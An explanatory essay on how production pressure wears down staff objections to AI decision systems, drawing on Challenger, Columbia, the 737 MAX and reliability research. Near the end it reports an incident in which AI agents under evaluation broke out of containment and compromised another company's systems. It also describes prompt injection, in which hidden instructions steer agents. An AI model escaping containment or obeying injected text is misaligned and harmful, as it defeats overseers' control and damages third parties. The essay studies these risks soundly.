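# Competitive pressure and the loss of internal dissent about AI system outputs

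## Internal dissent about AI outputs and the research on it

Internal dissent about AI outputs is any objection that people inside an organisation raise to what its software predicts, scores or recommends. Insurers, banks, employers and police forces run AI decision systems, which include the software and the staff and rules that turn its outputs into decisions. These organisations rely on those staff to notice when an output is wrong. Whether staff keep noticing errors and speaking up about them depends partly on production pressure, which is pressure from rivals, schedules, budgets or targets to deliver more, or sooner. Most of the research on how production pressure affects dissent comes from aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight, and predates the use of machine learning in offices.

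In a hypothetical case, a health insurer's AI system recommends paying for fourteen days in a rehabilitation unit for a patient recovering from a broken hip. A reviewer reads the physiotherapist's notes, sees that the patient lives alone and cannot yet climb the stairs to her flat, and thinks she needs closer to thirty days.

She can override the system and approve thirty days in this one case. If she has seen the same shortfall in a dozen other hip patients who live alone, she can report the pattern and dispute how the software treats the whole group. Or she can object to deployment and argue that the insurer should not use the system for rehabilitation claims yet, or at all.

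A reviewer at an insurer can override an AI output in minutes as part of her job. A pattern of errors is hard for her to see because her colleagues hold most of the relevant cases, so someone has to combine the records. Objecting to deployment means opposing a decision that senior people have already made and paid for, perhaps because a rival insurer settles claims faster. A firm may handle one of these kinds of dissent well and another very badly. If reviewers correct the same error four hundred times a month and nobody asks why, the override rate looks healthy but the software still has the fault.

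To disagree with an AI system's output, a reviewer needs the patient's file, time to read it, the skill to judge it, and a way to enter a different answer. She also needs a reason to bother, since disagreeing takes effort and can lose her goodwill, and few people keep doing it if overrides lower their productivity score. Finally, she needs standing, meaning that someone with the power to change the outcome owes her an answer. Competition can erode all of these without anyone intending to silence her. A higher daily quota can take away the time to read the file, and a launch date promised to investors can leave no one willing to consider an objection to deployment.

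### Drift, silence and deference to machines

Three bodies of research are relevant to her position: investigations of disasters, studies of why employees speak up or stay silent, and studies of hazardous operations that almost never fail.

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which people come to accept a known departure from a standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, describes organisations that accept degraded states as normal when they see no immediate consequences. At the insurer, this might start with an error rate of two per cent where the contract allowed one. If no regulator intervenes, staff may treat two per cent as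 the baseline after a year, and a new reviewer who complains about it may seem to have misunderstood the job.

The term "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 contrasted leaving a declining organisation (exit) with trying to change it from within (voice). Workplace researchers use the term for raising a concern or suggestion with someone who could act on it, and call the opposite silence. Much of their work concerns psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors and raise doubts without punishment or humiliation. The management scholar Amy Edmondson made the concept prominent in 1999. Kroll and colleagues think psychological safety is central to safety, though they add that the literature on diverse and psychologically safe teams has measured productivity and profit more often than accidents. They also point out that leading AI developers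 change employers when they think a firm doesn't take safety seriously. A claims reviewer has less choice, but when either leaves, the firm has fewer people inclined to object.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. It acts before there is any doubt to voice. A reviewer who glances at "fourteen days" and finds it plausible has nothing to report. Kroll and colleagues trace a related problem to a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge: people employed as backups to automation generally make poor ones, because without active control they grow complacent and lose track of the situation. An Uber test car killed a person with a bicycle in 2018 after its software failed to recognise the victim, and prosecutors later charged the safety driver. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) relays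 a warning that rules requiring human oversight can likewise lead staff to rubber-stamp outputs and then take the blame for failures they could hardly have prevented.

### High-reliability organizations

A high-reliability organization runs hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the power operations of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, later including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group began by asking how organizations so prone to failure had avoided it. Formal questionnaires were of little use because nobody yet knew what to ask, so the researchers relied on intensive case studies.

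In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report that aircraft carriers had a steep hierarchy on paper, as they expected, but that flight operations ran differently. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority, and in the right circumstances the obligation, to suspend flying at once without asking a superior. Officers might later review or criticise the decision, but they did not penalise a sailor for being wrong and often publicly congratulated one for being right. This rule gave sailors the means, the reason and the standing to dissent.

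The crews also had many ways to catch a mistake. For each landing, sailors set the four engines that control the arresting cables to suit the incoming aircraft's weight and speed, while as many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening in. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners paid little attention to the chatter itself but reacted almost instantly to anything that did not fit. By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had cost an aircraft.

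The carriers also faced pressure to save money. The Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, at visibly higher risk. Although sailors could stop a landing, the Navy found it hard to refuse a deployment. Rochlin and colleagues call it a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that it is not ready until the situation is "far into the red zone".

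In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five principles. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises them for computer scientists, and each applies fairly directly to the insurer.

Preoccupation with failure means that staff study every known error and near miss, and treat a quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. At the insurer, a month without overrides would start an inquiry, because the software might have been flawless or the reviewers might have stopped opening the files. The principle depends on hearing about failures. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* lists limited access to information as an obstacle to it, and an insurer seldom learns what happened to the patient it sent home.

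Reluctance to simplify means keeping people with different training around, so that the firm does not settle too quickly on one explanation of an odd event. If overrides cluster among hip patients who live alone, for example, a manager may conclude that the reviewers are soft-hearted, while someone who knows the data may suspect that the software has no information on who lives alone. The firm should test both explanations.

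A few people must also have what is called sensitivity to operations, which means knowing at every moment what the operation is doing and checking whether its behaviour follows from its known inputs. For example, an analyst might notice that approved stays became two days shorter after Tuesday's update, which an accuracy figure from before launch could not show.

Teams with a commitment to resilience practise responding to unexpected failures. The insurer would rehearse a week of handling claims by hand. This matters for dissent because managers who cannot run the business without the system will find reasons to reject any objection that would mean switching it off.

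The 1999 paper called its last principle "under-specification of structures", now usually known as deference to expertise. Decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank, and anyone may raise an alarm. On a hip claim, a rehabilitation nurse would have more authority than the product manager. Roberts adds that authority moved this way in emergencies and when work was fast-paced, while routine decisions stayed hierarchical. Enthusiasts tend to omit this qualification.

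### The dispute with normal accident theory

A rival school doubted that good organisation could ever be enough to prevent serious accidents. *Accidents, Normal*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, sets out the theory he developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argues that serious accidents are rare but inevitable, and in that sense normal, in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if small failures in separate parts can combine in ways that no designer or operator foresaw. It is tightly coupled if its processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, each of them easy to handle alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by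 following their training.

Perrow describes a dilemma that bears on who should be able to object. He argues that tight coupling calls for central control, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, while complexity calls for local control, because only the people close to the work can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He thinks it difficult, perhaps impossible, to have both. High-reliability researchers replied that aircraft carriers came close. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) describe the answer as centralised goals and culture combined with decentralised decisions.

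The political scientist Scott Sagan sharpened the debate between normal accident theory and high-reliability theory in 1993 with *The Limits of Safety*, which used both to examine accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, high-reliability theory fared worse, because safety lost out to group interests, production pressures and "macho" values. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, are not persuaded that the record settles the debate. A reader can take the same near misses as proof of luck or of effective defences.

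Leveson and colleagues fault both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers on the engineering. Perrow's scheme classes commercial aircraft as dangerous, but they rarely crash, and he conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred a system's coupling from its accident record. The high-reliability researchers treated air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that people ran well. Leveson and colleagues argue that engineers had deliberately loosened the coupling, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft, so that controllers had time to correct mistakes. If so, air traffic control's good safety record does not refute Perrow, and it is partly due to slack rather than culture. The same would apply to a claims office, where a reviewer with a day to spare can catch mistakes that an equally conscientious reviewer with ninety seconds would miss.

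The more damaging criticism is that the Berkeley group picked organisations with excellent records and described what they had in common, which social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable. A study of successes alone cannot show whether failed organisations held the same briefings and gave the same speeches about safety. If they did, those practices do not explain the excellent records. Roberts, a founder of the field, acknowledges three decades later that most high-reliability research still selects cases this way. Disaster research has the opposite fault. Perrow observes that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, and no one examines the plants that had both and ran without incident.

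*The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) reports the group's reply that it chose its cases deliberately and never meant them as a test. The group wanted to describe how work gets done in places where society does not tolerate failure, and it offered no recommendations. "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there", Rochlin wrote. La Porte denied that his theory competed with Perrow's and called it a follow-up. Perrow rejected that description and suspected that the researchers had grown too close to the crews they studied.

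This defence of the researchers is fair, but it means dropping the causal claim. A manager who adopts the five principles is copying practices carefully described at successful places, without evidence from these studies that copying them lowers the accident rate elsewhere.

Williams and Yampolskiy report an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that tries to reconcile high-reliability theory with Perrow's account of accidents by considering how organisations change over time. In their account, high-reliability theory describes an organisation while its practices hold. "Practical drift" follows, in which local habits gradually depart from written procedure because the shortcuts are efficient and nothing goes wrong. When an emergency demands close coordination, people can no longer provide it, and the resulting accident looks like the kind Perrow described.

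The camps are closer than their quarrel suggests on whether dissent is worth protecting. Perrow reserves "normal" for a rare class of accident and says preventable failures cause far more. He counts Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as avoidable. He lists production pressures among the reasons preventable accidents still happen, and thinks these pressures are rising with global competition, privatisation and deregulation. Internal objections might have some effect on preventable accidents even if his theory is entirely right.

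### From the flight deck to the firm

The original organisations were a navy, a federal agency and a regulated utility. None risked losing its customers the next quarter to a rival with laxer checks. Leveson and colleagues point out that safety was the mission, or close to it, for several of the organisations studied, and that the researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. Most firms have a different main purpose, and their staff receive other signals that compete with what managers say about safety. For example, before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station.

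The crews also knew their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Leveson and colleagues doubt that firms competing on innovation can meet either condition. A firm that buys a model it cannot inspect and replaces it every few months is even further from meeting them. Its reviewers may have only just learned where the old version tends to go wrong when the new one arrives.

Even the sailor's right to stop the flying makes sense only because aborting a landing at sea almost always makes the aircraft safer. At a busy airport, the same manoeuvre has brought pilots too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. An insurer can halt automated refusals with similarly little risk to patients if it pays the disputed claims in the meantime. If it halts all claims processing, the objection causes a different harm by making patients wait for treatment.

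Two further differences get less attention. The first concerns outside scrutiny. One of the criteria for a high-reliability organization that Roberts reproduces is that outsiders notice and criticise any lapse almost at once. They do so when a carrier loses an aircraft at sea, but a patient discharged sixteen days early may never find out that software had a part in it. The scrutiny that held the carriers accountable is therefore missing where competition is strongest. The second difference, which Dobbe takes from Leveson, is between reliability and safety. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Software that limits every hip patient to fourteen days of care, without a single exception or outage, is very reliable but can be unsafe for patients who need longer.

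High-reliability research can be hard to apply even where nobody disputes the goal, as in hospitals. Medicine took a strong interest in this research after a 1999 report on preventable deaths in American hospitals. But Keppler, writing for the Academy of Management, reports that the scholars Christopher Myers and Kathleen Sutcliffe think hospitals often still have a long way to go. In one failure he describes, a nurse sees a patient getting worse at night and hesitates to wake the surgeon.

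### Applying the research to AI

Dietterich argues that in high-risk uses the software and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organization, and that nobody should deploy AI where the people cannot manage this. In his example, police in South Wales used face recognition in fifteen deployments at public events. They found 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alarms were wrong. He can imagine a police force coping with that if officers check each alarm by hand and look for patterns in the errors, but not an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed. An objection to deployment on these grounds is stronger than a complaint about accuracy, because the objector can accept the vendor's error rate and still show that the staff have no time to catch the errors.

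Another of Dietterich's proposals is harder to reconcile with dissent. He would have AI systems monitor the human team for complacency, overconfidence and "bullheadedness", and halt operations if they detect these problems. But the software may classify a reviewer who repeatedly overrides the same recommendation as bullheaded, whether or not she is right.

Kroll and colleagues are warier of any measure that a firm could simply add. They list conditions that recur in past disasters, including permanent rush, hostility to bad news, and the habit of leaving hard decisions to operators who then take the blame. In their account of Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's own model showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The department, whose job was to warn of such risks, responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on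 bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. These cases were picked because they ended badly, so they have the weakness that Perrow identified, but they do show that a channel for bad news is not enough.

The central warning in *Unsafe at any AUC* comes from the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for treating culture as something to install, like an operating system. Kroll and colleagues apply her warning to dissent. A firm can appoint an official critic and change nothing, and in experiments devil's advocates have had limited effect when the group saw the role as a formality. Kroll and colleagues write that dissent needs "protected channels, standing, and real capacity to affect decisions". A junior pilot's override of a senior one stands only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a much larger one. The insurer would have to decide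 what a reviewer's objection can stop, and for how long, before it knows what stopping will cost or what its rivals will be doing at the time.

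## Recognising when a known fault has become accepted

Few organisations formally decide to accept a dangerous fault. At the insurer, acceptance might begin when a reviewer notices that the software gives too few days to hip patients who live alone. An analyst finds that the software has no information on who lives alone, which plausibly explains the shortfall. Since no patient has complained, a manager records it as a known limitation. An update then makes the shortfall slightly worse. The team compares the new error rate with last quarter's instead of with the contract, and raises the monitoring software's alert threshold. A year later, a new reviewer asks the insurer to stop using the system for these patients, and her manager asks her to show that it has harmed someone.

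Each of these decisions is easy to defend, but together they shift the burden of proof from the insurer, who once had to show that the system was safe for these patients, to the reviewer, who now has to show that it is dangerous. Investigators could follow the same sequence through nine years of memos and test reports in the Challenger case, from which Vaughan drew her idea of normalization.

### The O-rings, 1977 to 1985

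Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to hold back hot gas, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected the gas to touch the rings.

In a 1977 pressure test the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted memos for his branch chief to sign in 1978 and 1979, the first of which warned of gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The commission found no reply to either. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level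 review before the next launch, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

Thiokol's engineers suspected the putty that shielded the rings, and in April 1983 they reported that gas had probably jetted through small holes in it. They calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed in the laboratory. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Marshall relied on the margin between those figures, 5 to 6 per cent, and recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

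The engineers were probably right about the putty, but they did not remove the cause of the problem. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by forcing air into it, and the air made holes in the putty. NASA had raised the test pressure to be surer that the rings sealed, and as it did so, the share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then to 88. Witnesses from both organisations told the commission they had known that the leak test was adding to the damage.

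In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments, and for the first time heat reached a second, backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely and that it could happen again on the next flight, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Its analysis was eighteen pages long at one level of review, but by the top level it had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Reviewers at this time were accepting erosion because it was "within the data base", meaning that earlier flights had shown similar erosion. But the data base consisted of the faults themselves, so each damaged ring widened the range of damage that counted as normal.

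After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that a first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The backup ring had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until staff had resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The most senior shuttle managers apparently never learned of the constraint. Mulloy agreed when a commissioner suggested to him that NASA had relaxed its criteria as the damage grew.

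Some engineers did object. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice-president for engineering that the same failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!" because other departments were holding up the team assigned to fix the seals. In December, by Thiokol's account, Marshall wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote the request to close this one while the team was still looking for a solution. He told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called the entry a mistake, but it kept the constraint from coming up at the review for that flight.

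### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. In a teleconference that evening Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight. Marshall's managers challenged them. Someone pointed out that soot had also been found behind a ring after a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the 53°F flight had much more, but he could not quantify the danger when the managers asked him to. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

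Thiokol's staff left the call to confer privately for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with sketches and photographs and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching at any point. Thiokol withdrew its objection, and the next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into flight, killing all seven people on board.

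Lund later told the Rogers Commission that he had changed his mind because the burden of proof had been reversed. In earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly, but that evening the engineers were trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they could not. He said he did not notice the reversal until several days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that no such proof was possible. Five of the seals held on the day of the launch, so a prediction that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

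The engineers could have made a much better case from information they already had. That night the managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, a split that extreme would occur by chance about once in 300 times. The leak test accounts for part of the pattern, because all four cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure. But among the fifteen flights after that change, the joints between segments were damaged on all four cold flights and on only two of the eleven warm ones. An insurer would make the same mistake as the managers if it studied only the claims that led to complaints.

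### Columbia and the foam

In January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and breached the heat shield on its left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry sixteen days later, killing its crew of seven. In a summary published by Spaceflight Now, the investigators gave the organisational causes as much weight as the physical one.

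The shuttle's design rules did not allow the tank to shed any debris, but foam or other debris hit the shuttle on every flight. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the labels managers gave the problem over the next two decades. "In-family" meant that staff had met and understood the problem before, "accepted risk" meant that the programme had decided to tolerate a danger, and "no safety-of-flight issue" meant that there was no danger to the crew or vehicle. In 1992 a strike caused the largest area of tile damage in shuttle history. One NASA office closed the case as an accepted risk and another as not a safety issue, although these labels contradict each other about whether a danger existed.

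In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam came off a fitting called the bipod ramp and dented one of the boosters. NASA had classed every earlier bipod loss that it noticed as an anomaly, which staff had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. Photographic analysts recommended the same this time, but managers assigned an "action" instead, and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights. At the next readiness review, the manager responsible for the tank argued that foam had done no serious harm in 112 flights and wrongly claimed that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of no further loss from the same area at 99 per cent. The accident investigation board later counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, about 10 per cent. Two of the seven had gone unnoticed until the board asked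 NASA to look.

NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it would launch Node 2, a section of the space station, on 19 February 2004. By late 2002, meeting that date required ten flights in under sixteen months. More than half the slides at the monthly briefings to NASA's head covered how many spare days were left in the schedule. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but staff in both the shuttle and station programmes described it in detail, and the board believed the staff. The board concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam strikes, and it quoted no one who said that it had.

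After the launch, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing from military telescopes or satellites. The board listed eight occasions when NASA might have learned how bad the damage was. On one of them, a Defense Department officer had already begun looking for suitable equipment when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the request stopped. Managers wanted the engineers to show that pictures were "mandatory", which they could hardly do without first seeing the damage. The engineers' own analysis found no danger to the flight, and they agreed with it when a manager asked, but most of them still wanted the pictures. When NASA spotted a similar strike in 1988, it told the crew to inspect the damage straight away.

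Ham was more sceptical in private. During the flight she reread the argument that had justified flying after the October strike and e-mailed a colleague that it "was lousy then and still is". She had attended the meeting that accepted it and had not questioned it. According to the board, most of her questions about the foam concerned the next mission's schedule. The board used Vaughan's term for this history and recommended that an independent technical authority control waivers.

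### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was under competitive pressure, which the aircraft carriers never faced. When its European rival Airbus announced the fuel-saving A320neo, Boeing could design a new aircraft or put larger engines on the existing 737. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Boeing chose the 737 because this was faster and cheaper and would spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

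MCAS began as a minor function for rare occasions when the nose pointed steeply upwards. During development, Boeing gave it more authority over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the airflow. Someone assessed each change and found it acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made MCAS repeatedly force the nose down on two airliners, and 346 people died. The remaining aircraft kept carrying passengers between the crashes.

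The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists its main findings. The first is production pressure from competition with Airbus, and another is a "culture of concealment". The committee's *Final Committee Report* has a chapter on production pressure, which covers a countdown clock and a 2016 survey on undue pressure. The majority party's staff wrote the report, according to the committee's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

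Much of the committee's evidence was about engineers who worked for Boeing but certified its aircraft on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee was concerned that Boeing had put undue pressure on them, CBS News reported. In 2016 one of these engineers raised concerns inside the company, including the risk that MCAS would activate repeatedly. According to Business Jet Traveler, the engineer did not pass the concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. FAA managers also overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

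Boeing fits the idea of normalization less well than NASA does. MCAS had no long record of faults that passengers had survived, and the committee described people keeping quiet on purpose. Its chairman told reporters that Boeing staff had agreed at a 2013 meeting never to talk about MCAS outside the company. If the regulator had treated MCAS as a new function, it might have required simulator training, which would have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. MCAS does resemble the shuttle in how it grew, since Boeing judged each change against the previous version.

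### What a clean record is worth

Managers in both shuttle cases pointed to past flights. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one pull of the trigger is no reason to feel safer about the next. Surviving still provides some information, and we can calculate how much.

NASA had flown the shuttle successfully 24 times before Challenger's last flight. If each flight had the same independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)^24. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 11.7 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the record could not rule out a risk of losing more than one shuttle in every nine flights. With a risk of 1 per cent per flight, which no airline would tolerate, NASA would still have had a 79 per cent chance of a perfect record. For longer records, dividing three by the number of successes gives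 approximately the highest risk that cannot be ruled out at 95 per cent confidence.

The estimated risk depends on which successful flights are counted. Counting all 112 flights without serious harm from foam puts the risk below about 2.6 per cent per flight. But NASA knew of large foam losses from the bipod ramp on only three of those flights, and the other 109 gave no evidence of whether a shuttle could survive such a loss. Three harmless losses are compatible with a 63 per cent chance that the next one destroys the shuttle. The calculation also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones. Challenger's final flight did not, because its joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight.

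An AI system can make ten thousand decisions in a week, so a week without a reported error looks far more reassuring than 24 shuttle flights. If staff or customers notice and report every wrong decision, that record puts the error rate below about 0.03 per cent. But AI errors can be much harder to notice than a shuttle explosion. A patient sent home too early, for example, may blame her own slow recovery. If people notice and report only one error in a hundred, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent, or about 300 wrong decisions. If they report one in a thousand, it could be 30 per cent. If no one is in a position to notice errors, even a long record without reports tells us nothing about the error rate.

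A large total can also include very few cases from a particular group. If only forty of the ten thousand claims come from hip patients who live alone, the error rate for those patients could still be as high as about 7 per cent, even if the insurer knows that all forty decisions were correct.

Production pressure makes a lack of error reports more misleading. When a manager halves the time reviewers have for each file, they catch and report fewer errors, so the system's record looks better. The insurer would learn more by tracing 300 randomly chosen patients and checking whether each had enough care. If all of them did, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. That is a tighter limit than ten thousand decisions with no reported errors would give if people notice only one error in a hundred.

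### Signs in an AI deployment

The stages of the shuttle cases have counterparts in the records that most firms keep about their software.

| Stage | Shuttle programme | What to look for in an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A fault appears | Gas erodes a ring that it should never touch | Staff keep correcting the same kind of output, and nobody logs it |
| Someone explains it | Holes in the putty, with a calculated maximum for the damage | The log names a cause, but nobody has tested the explanation or removed the cause |
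| Managers declare it within experience | "Within the data base", "in-family" | An error class moves from "defect" to "known limitation"; reports compare it with last quarter instead of the requirement |
| The standard moves | Six waivers; an anomaly becomes an "action" | Someone loosens a threshold, mutes an alert or closes a ticket because it is old |
| Objectors must prove danger | Thiokol's engineers have to show that the seals will fail | A manager wants to see a harmed customer before pausing the system, and the objector has no access to outcomes |

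None of these signs proves that a firm has accepted something dangerous. All software has known limitations, and an alert that goes off forty times a day protects no one, so muting it may be sensible. The person checking should find out whether the firm ever set an error rate at which it would stop using the system, and what happened when the system reached it. The same check at NASA would have found six waivers. If the insurer agreed before launch to suspend the software when more than 2 per cent of hip patients needed extra days, and the figure is now 2.6 per cent, someone should be able to produce the decision to continue and the evidence for it.

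The date of a change can also help to tell drift from honest learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest that an AI company is learning if it changes its safety policies when it discovers something about the system, and drifting if it changes them when a competitor does something or a deadline approaches. The same test works just as well on an insurer's settings. If an analyst raised the alert threshold on the Thursday before a contract renewal, with no new data on the errors, the change needs explaining.

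Following one objection up through the organisation can also show where it was lost. The warning about cold weather disappeared somewhere between an eighteen-page analysis and a one-page chart, and the official minutes of a key meeting during Columbia's flight left out the foam strike. In a firm, a reviewer's report about patients who live alone may reach the executive committee only as part of an overall accuracy figure of 97 per cent. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because each person who shortened the report may have thought that the detail mattered only to the level below.

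### AI developers and trust in model outputs

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies these ideas to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Barkett and colleagues look for four mechanisms. The first two, production pressure and false assurance from past success, are familiar from the shuttle. The third is "structural secrecy", a term they take from Vaughan, in which division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from the people who could act on it. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, since the developers write, carry out and enforce many of the safety tests meant to restrain them. They compare this with Boeing employees certifying Boeing's aircraft.

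The quality of their evidence varies by mechanism. On structural secrecy, they can point to safety researchers who left leading developers and said publicly that products had taken priority. On false assurance, they argue that each model released without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to justify for the next, even as signs of trouble build up. They cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents still under evaluation broke out of their containment and compromised another company's systems. They also state that the burden of proof at AI developers has shifted exactly as it did at NASA. For this they cite mostly theoretical writing about AI races, and no record of a release meeting in which someone had to prove danger. The claim may well be true, but the same claim about Thiokol was convincing because of testimony from people like Lund.

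Barkett and colleagues write that what they can see from outside is equally consistent with drift and with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They concede that AI developers think about such risks far more than NASA or Boeing did, but doubt that awareness is enough while the structure stays the same. An engineer could measure an eroded O-ring with a gauge, but it is often unclear whether a language model's odd output is a warning or ordinary behaviour, so there may be no agreed standard to drift from.

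*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length a 2025 essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which describes a more specific case. The essay is about software that lets a language model take actions, such as sending e-mail or changing files, in response to text that a stranger may have written. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection, and the model may follow them. Rehberger argues that vendors know that model outputs are unreliable but increasingly treat them as trustworthy, and relax or drop human checks because "it worked last time".

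The calculation from clean records is harder to apply to Rehberger's case because it assumes that each use carries the same independent risk, and attackers do not choose their moment at random. A company can run its e-mail assistant for a year without an incident because no one has yet thought it worth attacking, so that year is almost no evidence of what will happen when someone does. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, worries that nobody will act on prompt injection until it causes a loss big enough to make the news. He and Rehberger are giving informed warnings, but neither measures how often firms have dropped their checks.

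### Sincere belief and known risk

Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. That choice exposes their argument to Perrow's complaint about disaster research, and they acknowledge that such cases can show how the process works but not how often it ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. If the pattern is that common, most organisations that show it on a given day will not have a catastrophe soon.

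Knowing that engineers have grown used to a fault is not enough to tell whether a system is in trouble. The Challenger file includes a 1984 letter to Mulloy from George Morefield, an engineer at another booster company, about the Titan, an older rocket with similar joints. Gas had routinely broken through the putty in the Titan's test motors too, but more than a thousand of its joints had flown without a failure. Morefield thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail and wanted a panel to study the putty.

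People also disagree about what the managers believed. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. According to Barkett and colleagues, Vaughan argues that the people who approved the launch sincerely thought it safe because their organisation had given them reasons to think so for years. She contrasts them with the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the advantages and disadvantages of breaking a safety rule and then breaks it.

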